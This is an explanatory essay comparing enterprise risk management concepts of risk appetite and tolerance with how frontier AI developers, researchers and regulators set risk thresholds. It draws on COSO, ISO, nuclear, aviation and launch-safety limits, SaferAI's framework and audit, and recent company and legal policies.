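# Risk appetite and risk tolerance in setting limits for frontier AI

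## What risk appetite and risk tolerance mean in enterprise risk management

Risk appetite and risk tolerance are terms from enterprise risk management (ERM), the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks together, under its board, to meet its objectives. An organisation's risk appetite is the broad amount of risk it is willing to accept in pursuit of value. Its risk tolerance, in the original sense, is the variation it will accept around a specific objective. Banks, manufacturers, hospitals and universities use both terms. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and regulators have also applied them to the most capable AI systems, where most of the harm from a failure would fall on people outside the company.

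The best-known definitions come from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body that five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives set up in 1985. COSO issued its first enterprise risk management (ERM) framework in 2004, after a run of corporate scandals, and revised it in 2017. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) starts from the premise that every organisation faces uncertainty, and that management has to decide how much of it to accept while trying to create value for stakeholders. ERM in this tradition aims for an amount of risk that the organisation has knowingly chosen, rather than the lowest possible risk.

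### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Risk appetite covers the whole organisation or a broad class of its objectives, while risk tolerance applies to a specific objective. COSO defined tolerance in 2004 as the "acceptable level of variation relative to achievement of a specific objective" and advised measuring it in the same units as the objective. For instance, a maker of engineered wood aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet but lets its production staff go up to 1.5 flaws if cheaper raw material saves at least 10%. A foreman can check the target, the permitted variation and the condition attached to it.

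Risk capacity is the most risk an organisation "is able to absorb", according to the glossary of *Applying enterprise risk management to environmental, social and governance-related risks* (2018), by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Capacity depends on resources such as capital, whereas an organisation decides its appetite. A company with large reserves may therefore want very little risk. Appetite can also exceed capacity, since a fragile company may want more risk than it could survive.

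The wood manufacturer example comes from *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), which COSO commissioned, though the views in it are the authors' own. Larry Rittenberg is an accounting professor and a former chair of COSO, and Frank Martens, then at the accounting firm PwC, helped write the 2004 framework. In their account, management sets objectives with the board's oversight, then states the risk appetite it thinks acceptable in pursuing them. The board reviews the statement and concurs, or requires changes if it finds the appetite badly communicated or out of line with shareholders' values. Management then sets tolerances for the units that do the work. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) has the board challenge management slightly more, by "reviewing, challenging, and concurring", but like the 2012 paper it gives people outside the organisation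 no role in these decisions.

Rittenberg and Martens's paper gives the example of a lender whose stated appetite is that losses on impaired loans should not exceed 0.25% of its loan portfolio. The lender has little tolerance for exceeding that level and expects significant remediation once losses pass 0.28%. On a $10 billion portfolio, the appetite would be $25 million of losses, the remediation point would be $28 million, and the $3 million between them would be the tolerance. Appetite here is the limit, and tolerance is the amount by which losses may exceed it. This is nearly the reverse of the usage in AI writing, where a "tolerance" is usually a level of risk that a developer must not exceed.

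Both of the lender's figures refer to losses it can count. It sees each year how close it came, and it adjusts the numbers annually in light of the economic cycle. Other tolerances have no such tally behind them. One organisation in the same paper will not accept more than a 5% risk that a new line of business reduces its operating earnings by more than 5% over the next ten years. In symbols:

P(earnings reduced by more than 5% within ten years) ≤ 5%

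The statement sets a severity, a period and a maximum probability. Somebody has to estimate the probability beforehand, because the accounts will show only whether the venture damaged earnings, and one outcome is poor evidence of what the odds were. The example also doesn't fit COSO's definition well, since a ceiling on the chance of a bad result is hard to describe as variation around a target. The statement is already close to what AI researchers call a risk threshold.

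Risk appetite itself can be expressed as a probability. Rittenberg and Martens give the example of a financial institution that sets its economic capital, the capital it needs to stay solvent, at 6% of total assets. A cautious board might want 99.9% confidence that capital will stay above that level, meaning that it does so in 999 of 1,000 runs of the institution's model. A bolder board might accept 95% confidence for the same level, which makes the chance of a shortfall fifty times as high (5% rather than 0.1%). Rittenberg and Martens acknowledge that such modelling needs a great deal of data. Some risks are also hard to model this way, so management and the board still have to debate how much risk is too much.

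### No level is right for everyone

In COSO's literature, Rittenberg and Martens write that there is no universal risk appetite, "nor is there a 'right' risk appetite". They ask boards and managers to choose one, understand the trade-offs and state it clearly enough for others to act on. They describe with some respect a defence contractor that staked its existence on developing a new military truck. The company would have closed if the government order had gone elsewhere. The board had debated the decision at length, investors knew about the risk (the share price fell to historic lows), and the company would probably have failed more slowly if it had not taken it.

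They observe that some firms take on a high appetite for regulatory risk because fines cost much less than compliance. The second company they describe ignored many health and safety regulations and paid the fines as they came. It failed to appreciate that the government could also shut down its operations. Its risk appetite covered small, recurring fines but not closure, which would have ended the business.

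Rittenberg and Martens conclude that the firm had articulated and implemented its appetite poorly, not that the appetite was wrong. Their diagnosis does not consider the workers whom the regulations protected. They judge an appetite by whether it takes account of shareholders' interests and of the type and size of the risks the organisation has to manage. This follows from COSO's definition of risk, which the COSO and WBCSD glossary gives as the possibility that events will affect the achievement of the entity's own strategy and objectives. An organisation can make other people's safety one of its objectives, but the definition does not oblige it to. A health-care provider in the 2012 paper does so, reserving its lowest appetite for risks to safety and compliance.

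### ISO's definitions and COSO's revisions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined the same terms in Guide 73, the 2009 vocabulary that preceded its *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2022). Guide 73, as Wolters Kluwer quotes it, defines risk appetite as the "amount and type of risk" that an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain", which is close to COSO's meaning. The two differ on risk tolerance. CMSWire's *Do you know the difference between risk tolerance and risk appetite* reproduces ISO's definition, under which tolerance is how willing an organisation or a stakeholder is to live with the risk left "after risk treatment" while pursuing its objectives. Risk treatment means whatever the organisation has done to reduce or share the risk, so ISO's tolerance applies to the risk that remains. COSO instead defines tolerance as a band around a target, and its definition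 does not allow for a stakeholder's tolerance.

ISO's general risk management standard of 2009, ISO 31000, leaves out appetite and tolerance, although ISO's own vocabulary includes both. Under the standard, managers evaluate risks against "risk criteria", the terms of reference they use to judge whether a risk is significant. A practitioner's commentary published on Finyear takes the omission as a sign that no commonly accepted definitions existed, and calls COSO's definitions "less than useful", especially its definition of tolerance. Usage has remained unsettled since. Boultwood (2025), in a column for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, defines tolerance as the "specific maximum risk" an organisation is willing to take, so people working on AI did not invent the use of tolerance to mean a hard limit.

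COSO's own wording also changed slightly. By 2014 COSO was describing tolerance as acceptable variation "in performance", and the version that followed the 2017 framework, which COSO and WBCSD print, is "the boundaries of acceptable variation in performance related to achieving business objectives". Appetite, which covered only the amount of risk in the 2004 text, came to cover the "types and amount". The definition of ERM changed more. In 2004 it was a process for identifying potential events and keeping risk within the appetite; since 2017 it has been the "culture, capabilities, and practices" that an organisation relies on to manage risk as it sets and carries out its strategy.

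In May 2020 COSO (2020) released a further paper by Martens and Rittenberg, *Risk Appetite – Critical to Success*. Its new emphasis was that appetite should be flexible enough to follow changing conditions and is "much more than a metric", as Journal of Accountancy's *COSO provides new guidance on risk appetite* (2020) summarises it. The guidance favours tying appetite to strategy and future action over the common practice of assigning a target appetite to each metric. Like the 2012 paper, it stresses that appetite and tolerance are different ideas.

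### Michael Power's criticism

Power (2009), an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a serious criticism of the concept after the 2008 financial crisis. In *The risk management of nothing*, he argued that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the crisis. He wanted regulators, managers and boards to understand appetite as something that emerges from a continuing process inside the organisation, "involving values as much as metrics". He also objected that ERM in practice followed the "logic of the audit trail" and preserved the boundaries of the organisation when it should have challenged them. Banks were dangerous to one another because they were connected, so a bank could stay within all its own limits and still fail along with its counterparties. Power concluded that the security ERM provides is at best confined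 to certain states of the world and at worst illusory.

Rittenberg and Martens respond to a related doubt under the heading "Can it Be Done?", though they do not mention Power. They report that sceptics think articulating an appetite is too difficult, or that it adds overhead to something managers already consider when they set strategy. They reply that the financial crisis showed the harm of not trying. If financial institutions had clearly communicated an appetite for mortgage-backed instruments, they argue, boards would probably have asked what would happen if housing failures departed from the historical model, or if mortgages failed together. In a 2011 survey they cite, fewer than half of the respondents had a formal process for developing and communicating risk appetite.

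That is a fair answer to the charge of uselessness, since most firms had not adopted the tool and it can hardly be blamed for all of the crash. It is a weaker answer to Power. The paper's claim that a written risk appetite would have led boards to ask the right questions is conjecture, and it gives no example of a bank that was saved this way. It also does not explain how a limit that one firm sets for itself would reflect danger that arises between firms. COSO later said that appetite is more than a metric, which is closer to Power's view of what appetite should be but does not address his point about interconnection.

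### Frontier AI and the Seoul commitments

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models and systems whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced in existence, so the systems that qualify change as the technology advances. Governments and developers worry that such systems could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, or act harmfully outside human control. Developers have responded by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic issued the first well-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

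Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of model ability at which extra safety measures become necessary. For example, a company might decide that a model needs stronger security and stricter controls on use if it can substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the company has to put the measures in place before going further. The threshold describes what the model can do, but not how probable an attack is or what probability of attack should make the company stop.

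In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", to explain how it had chosen them, and to take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Companies can define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used, and the commitments set no maximum level of risk.

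## Risk thresholds: from a company's appetite to a limit on harm to the public

The Seoul commitments called for companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk but did not specify how. A month later, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) described what such a threshold could contain and how a company could use it in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They define a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm. In one of their examples, an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Much of the paper is about how to choose X and Y.

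Koessler and colleagues count only harm to society and exclude business risks to the developer. The developer is then setting a limit on harm that falls mostly on other people. The lender that accepts impairment losses of 0.25% loses its own money and keeps the interest that other borrowers pay. An AI developer collects the revenue from a new model, while most of the people a biological attack would kill have never dealt with the company. Some of them may gain from the model's use in medicine or at work, but they have no vote on the board and no shares to sell if they dislike the risk. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so the developer's losses are a poor measure of the public's.

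COSO's advice that no single risk appetite suits every organization is hard to apply to frontier AI. If each developer chooses its own level of risk, the public is exposed to the level chosen by the least cautious one.

### How the AI terms map onto COSO's

A risk threshold is a ceiling, so it is closer to COSO's risk appetite than to its risk tolerance. Rittenberg and Martens write that appetite "sets a limit beyond which additional risk should not be taken", whereas tolerances communicate a degree of flexibility. If their 5% limit for a new line of business referred to a number of deaths among the public instead of a fall in earnings, it would be a threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense.

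The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "tolerance" for the same kind of ceiling. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". ISO's definition is similar but specifies that the risk is what remains after treatment. NIST expects an organisation to define a reasonable tolerance for itself where no established guideline exists, and advises stopping development and deployment when a system's risks are unacceptable. NIST also notes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". This fits poorly with a definition based on the organisation's readiness to bear risk, because other people bear much of the risk that a company may be ready to run.

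NIST's online glossary defines risk tolerance both as an acceptable variance in performance and as an acceptable degree of risk or uncertainty, so readers of an AI policy have to check which meaning its author intends. Koessler and colleagues' scheme has no exact counterpart to COSO's band around a target. It also has none to risk capacity, because no amount of company capital can absorb deaths among the public.

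### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Compute thresholds are based on the number of floating-point operations used to train a model. This number is fairly easy to obtain and requires no tests of the finished model, but it is only a rough indicator of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and new model designs can raise a model's capabilities without extra compute. More efficient algorithms also lower the compute that a given capability requires. The paper placed the frontier of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ operations and considered 10²⁴ the most cautious threshold, though one that might impose needless regulatory burdens. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look.

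Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability that trigger extra safety measures. Koessler and colleagues class these thresholds as risk acceptance criteria, or conditions under which a risk counts as acceptable. A company that requires certain safeguards before releasing a model with a given capability has, in effect, decided what risk it accepts, even if it has never estimated that risk.

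Risk thresholds are defined directly in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, and they determine whether developing or deploying a system is acceptable at all. Some writers also use the term more loosely, for the boundaries between the risk categories into which the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems. Koessler and colleagues exclude those boundaries because the Act does not define them by likelihood and severity.

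### Direct and indirect use

A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating the risk of training or releasing a model and comparing the estimate with the threshold before it decides whether to proceed. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company adds safeguards and estimates again, or it does not go ahead. American law takes this approach to rocket launches, allowing an operator to start a flight only if the calculated risks to the public fall within fixed limits.

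When a company uses a risk threshold indirectly, it uses it to set a capability threshold and bases its decisions on that. It first builds a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's capabilities to real harm, with a probability or size for each step where possible. From this the company derives the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. For biological weapons, the steps are roughly that somebody wants to carry out an attack, turns to the AI model, gets help they could not have found elsewhere, produces a working weapon and uses it.

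A hypothetical example shows how a capability threshold can be derived from a risk limit. Suppose the limit is an added chance of 1 in 1,000 per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and specialists expect five serious attempts a year by people with access to the model. To stay within the limit, the model must raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 5,000 (1 in 1,000 divided by five). The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the specialists think the increase would be larger. This might be the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training past the points where such people usually fail. Evaluators can test a model for that ability, but they can't directly measure a 1 in 5,000 increase in an attempt's chance of success.

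Safeguards are part of the same calculation. If the company's refusals and monitoring stop nine in ten attempts from getting any help, the model helps only one attempt every two years, and the permissible increase for that attempt rises to 1 in 500. The capability threshold can therefore be higher for a well-guarded model than for one that anybody can download and modify.

The indirect route still requires risk estimates, but a company can make them once, at an earlier stage, and apply the result to many models. Any error in the estimates carries over into that result. If the true number of attempts is fifty a year, the permissible increase in the example is ten times too high, and later test results will not reveal the error.

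### Two limits and the ALARP principle

A single limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once its estimate falls just below that limit. British safety regulation addresses this by using two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes a risk between the two as tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

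In English law, "reasonably practicable" takes its meaning from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave out a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must therefore still adopt a safeguard when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

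Koessler and colleagues apply the two-tier scheme to AI. A developer whose risk estimate fell between the two limits would have to adopt every safeguard whose cost was not grossly out of proportion to the risk it removed. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a cost. Three months of extra testing plainly takes time and money, but a developer would probably also want to count the lead it lost to a competitor, and the public has little reason to give that loss much weight.

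### Numerical limits in other industries

Other industries have set numerical limits on risks to the public for decades. The figures below limit different quantities, so they are not directly comparable.

| Field | Limit | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | Probability of a catastrophic failure |
| UK nuclear power | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per year | Probability of death for an individual (upper and lower limits) |
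| US rocket launches | 10⁻⁴ per launch | Expected number of casualties among the public |
| Dutch nuclear power | 10⁻⁵ per year for 10 deaths, falling for larger accidents | Probability of an accident that kills at least that many people |

The British figures limit the risk to each individual, which works for a power station because few people live near it. A frontier AI model can affect almost anyone. If eight billion people each faced the lower British figure of one in a million per year, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. At the upper figure, it would be 800,000. The tolerability document on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, warns more generally against copying the limits. Its approach has been applied to other major industrial risks, but not always with the same limits, because some hazards are arguably more acceptable than others.

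The American launch limit is a cap on expected casualties, calculated by multiplying the number of casualties in each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) describes how the agency arrived at the current limit. Previously, a launch had to meet separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for falling debris, toxic release and distant blast. The FAA replaced these with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three hazards together. The old limits added up to 90 × 10⁻⁶, so the nominal total rose only slightly. But the FAA also decided to express the limit to one significant figure, to reflect the uncertainty of the calculations, so a launch at 149 × 10⁻⁶, about 66% above the old combined maximum, now rounds down and passes.

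The FAA cited the US Air Force, which had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the old limit and concluded that it could relax the limit without harming public safety. It also noted that NASA had made a similar change and that the new rule would save the industry and the government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million in waiver costs. The Air Force's record is limited evidence, because even if all 5,000 launches had run at the maximum risk for each hazard, they would have produced an expected 0.45 casualties in total, so the absence of casualties could not show whether the risk estimates were right. The FAA made much the same point when Orbital Sciences, a launch company, asked it to use the historical record to set a more realistic limit on the risk to any one individual. It replied that a few thousand launches without a casualty were the expected outcome, and kept the limit at one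 in a million.

The expected number of casualties is the same for a small accident and a proportionately rarer disaster. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in 100 million chance of 10,000 casualties both come to 10⁻⁴. The rule in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Safety criteria*) partly corrects for this by requiring separate protection against high-consequence events. One way to comply is to ensure that any reasonably foreseeable failure, however unlikely, would cause no more than 10⁻³ expected casualties if it happened.

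Dutch nuclear law builds the aversion to large accidents into the limit itself. As ANVS (2020), the Dutch nuclear regulator, explains in its guide to risk analysis, the chance of an accident that directly kills at least 10 people outside the plant should not exceed 10⁻⁵ a year. For N times as many deaths, the permitted chance is N² times smaller:

P(at least 10 × N deaths in a year) ≤ 10⁻⁵ / N²

The limit is 10⁻⁵ for 10 deaths (N = 1), or once in 100,000 years, 10⁻⁷ for 100 deaths (N = 10), and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 deaths (N = 100), or once in a billion years. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the permitted probability a hundred times smaller, so the number of deaths multiplied by the probability falls tenfold. Koessler and colleagues call this decline exponential, but the limit is inversely proportional to the square of N. An exponential decline that matched the first two values would reach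 10⁻²⁷ at 1,000 deaths.

Dutch nuclear operators test their plants against the limit with a three-level analysis. They calculate the probability that the core melts, then the radioactive releases that could follow, and finally the consequences for people outside the plant. This analysis, which serves the purpose a risk model would serve for AI, relies on known reactor designs and the failure rates of their parts. If the Dutch formula were extended to an accident with a million deaths, it would permit a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which nobody could verify for an AI system.

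### Choices in defining a threshold

A threshold for AI has to specify which scenarios it covers. Ten separate limits of 1 in 10,000, one for each way a model might cause a disaster, allow a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. A single limit on the total risk avoids this but requires an estimate for every scenario. Scenarios can also fall outside a limit. ACTA, a company that commented on the FAA's rule, objected that the rule left out spacecraft that fail in orbit and later fall back out of control. The FAA agreed and explained that the law lets it license only deliberate reentries. A threshold for AI could have a similar gap if it covered a developer's own service but not stolen copies of the model.

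The strictness of a risk limit depends as much on the period or activity it covers as on the probability it sets. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour, nuclear limits per year and the FAA's limits for space launches per launch, but an AI model has no natural unit of this kind. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per year comes to roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years, and a limit for each model permits more total risk as companies release more models. The territory a limit covers also matters, because a national regulator might count only harm at home while people in other countries use the same model.

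Causation is harder to settle for AI than for a reactor. The Dutch limit counts only direct deaths. When someone uses a model to carry out an attack, the attacker, the developer and perhaps a supplier of materials have all contributed, so a threshold has to specify how much of the harm to attribute to the model. The cybercrime illustration counts only the increase in likelihood, known as marginal risk, which depends on the chosen baseline.

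The acceptable level of risk depends on how harms compare with benefits and on what it costs to reduce the risk, both of which Koessler and colleagues include. A model that speeds up medical research may justify more risk than one that only improves advertising, though the people who gain are not always the ones in danger. American launch rules make some allowance for people's different positions by permitting ten times as much individual risk for workers at neighbouring launch operations as for other members of the public.

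Koessler and colleagues also ask how cautious a threshold should be when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁴, the best estimate is 10⁻⁵, and analysts cannot rule out 10⁻³. The system then meets the limit on the best estimate but not on the pessimistic one. In launch safety, a presentation by the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommends applying the limit to a best estimate, and the FAA's rounding also favours the operator. Both practices are easier to defend for rockets, where an error would probably kill a few people, than for frontier AI, which has a much shorter record and whose worst failures could be far larger.

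### Informing decisions, and who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions about frontier AI without determining them. They want companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved. Dutch nuclear law makes a comparable distinction. The regulator must refuse a licence if a plant exceeds the radiation doses permitted for the accidents its designers planned for, but may choose whether to refuse one if the estimated chance of a more extreme accident is above the limit.

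This is sensible advice for a company that wants to act well. But it leaves considerable discretion to a company under commercial pressure, because management can exceed a limit that only informs its decisions and then explain why. The Dutch regulator also has discretion, but it isn't under pressure to sell a product.

Partly for that reason, who sets the limit matters more than it did in COSO's setting. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define AI risk thresholds, since the risk falls on the public. NIST has so far declined to prescribe a risk tolerance, but its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is under revision. The FAA's experience suggests that the public may have little say even when a public regulator sets the limit. The agency has a legal duty to promote commercial launches as well as to protect people from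 them. When it proposed its new limit in 2014, seven of the nine parties that commented were companies.

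## Turning a tolerance into measurable limits, and what companies now state

Koessler and colleagues would let a risk threshold inform a company's decisions, whereas the research organisation SaferAI wants companies to treat it as binding. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for translating an acceptable level of risk into levels of model ability and safeguard strength that staff can measure. Under this procedure, development stops if the safeguards are too weak for the model's abilities.

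### From a tolerance to paired thresholds

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a ceiling that it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues want developers to eventually express this as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Because severity is often hard to quantify, they also accept a described scenario with a probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The scenario may be the better form even when the data improve, because a product of probability and severity has the same weakness as the American launch limit on expected casualties.

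Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. Until then, they want developers to publish their own tolerances, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They argue that a company that publishes no tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

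The developer then builds risk models. Nuclear engineers work forwards from an initial fault to its possible consequences, and backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and the paper recommends doing the same for AI. Experts might put figures on the steps through a Delphi survey, in which they give estimates, see the others' answers and revise their own. They could estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Results on a test made up of such tasks would correspond to estimated changes in real-world risk, unlike results on an ordinary benchmark.

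The developer derives two kinds of threshold from the risk model. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, usually a model's score on a test, though the paper also recommends watching outside signals such as growing criminal use of language models. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. A security level checked by outside auditors might measure protection against theft, and the number of conversations a month in which users get round the model's refusals might measure protection against misuse. If the model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold. If they can't, the developer must pause development until they do.

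Developers can do most of this work before the final training run. Strong containment takes a long time to build, and a planned release date puts pressure on staff to compromise. Developers can predict which key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds a model will cross by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. During training and after release, they keep running tests meant to find the limit of what the model can do.

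### How tolerance, KRI and KCI determine one another

Campos and colleagues describe a three-way relationship in which setting any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. In symbols, if R is the estimated risk from a model with capability k under controls of strength c, and T is the tolerance, the developer must ensure that

R(k, c) ≤ T

R rises with capability and falls as the controls get stronger. In an example the paper labels fictional, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks taken from security competitions, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The paper refers to damages "below $500M", but it must mean at least that much.) The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which level 3 should stop criminal groups from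 stealing a model and level 4 should stop most states.

The table below extends the example with invented figures. Each is the yearly chance of at least $500 million in damage from one model.

| Cybench score | Security level 2 | Security level 3 | Security level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 8% | 2% | 0.7% |

With a tolerance of 1%, a model that scores 60% needs level 3 and one that scores 80% needs level 4. A company that can't get beyond level 3 has to limit capability to a score somewhere between those two. If it releases the 80% model at level 3, it has accepted a 2% risk, even if its stated tolerance is still 1%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the 60% model needs level 4 and no level in the table is enough for the 80% model. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice the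 controls are often fixed and developers can mainly vary capability.

The calculation depends on accurate estimates of R, and the paper notes in a footnote that linking capabilities to risk in this way "remains challenging" with current methods. SaferAI has since tried to supply such estimates for cyberattacks. The example also omits misuse by customers, which is a large part of the problem. A security level limits theft of the model, but a criminal with an ordinary account doesn't need to steal it, so a limit on total damage would need a second KCI for customer misuse.

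Tests can also stop being informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that in August 2026 Anthropic reported less confidence than before in part of its assessment of an unreleased internal model, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If every new model gets full marks on a test, the test can show that a model has passed the threshold but not by how much, and the choice of the next control depends on that margin.

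### Risk budgets, years and companies

Campos and colleagues compare a numerical tolerance to a budget that a developer divides among the capabilities it wants to build. If the total is 1% a year, a company that wants a strong coding model might allot 0.7 percentage points to cyberattacks and leave 0.3 for everything else, including biology. It would then need stricter controls on biology than a company that divided the budget evenly.

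A budget of 1% a year sounds small, but it accumulates. As an illustration, suppose that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of at least one such event in ten years is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If five companies each run a 1% risk, again independently, the chance that at least one of them contributes to such an event in a given year is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

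Over ten years, the chance of at least one event across the five companies would be about 39%. This assumes that the companies' safeguards fail independently, which is a simplification, because the same criminals can try every company's model and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. This overlap lowers the chance of at least one event but makes several failures at once more likely. In the extreme case where all five fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one event is 1% a year.

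Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the "aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems". If society accepts 1% a year in total, five developers cannot have 1% each. If their risks are independent, equal shares would be about 0.2% each. A sixth company would reduce them to about 0.17%, so the established companies would have to tighten their controls whenever a competitor arrived. Shares in proportion to use would let the largest company impose the most risk on the public, and an auction would let the richest do so. The paper explains how a developer divides its risk budget among capabilities, but not how to divide society's total among developers. Only a body with authority over all the developers could make that division and enforce it.

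### SaferAI's audit of twelve frameworks

SaferAI has used its framework to grade what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with only 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No framework combined a probability with a severity, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Companies could improve in other areas by copying one another, but none offers a good example on risk tolerance. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation,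 which includes tolerances.

The grades should be read with some caution because SaferAI marked the companies against its own framework, and Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both papers. A company that rejects numerical tolerances after careful thought would still score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality, that the scoring involved judgement, and that a document may not reflect what a company does.

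The audit also covers the policies only as they stood in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and Google DeepMind has moved to version 3.1.

### Legal duties without a common level

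European law now gives these documents some legal force but lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory chooses and justifies its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These are normally measurable tiers of model capability, to which it may add risk estimates, and it must allow a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise, it must first take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, then reassess the risks.

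Measure 4.2 is close to SaferAI's pause rule, but it applies to whatever limit the company chooses. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both comply, if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break than a promise to keep it below 1% a year, which regulators and litigants could test.

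### Anthropic's move away from absolute risk

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked much like a KRI and KCI scheme with an unstated tolerance. It tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security of roughly RAND level 4, which the old policy would have required at higher capability levels, is now a recommendation to the industry. In SaferAI's terms, the company may now relax the tolerance when a model's capabilities rise and it cannot put the matching control in place.

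Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to the public depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

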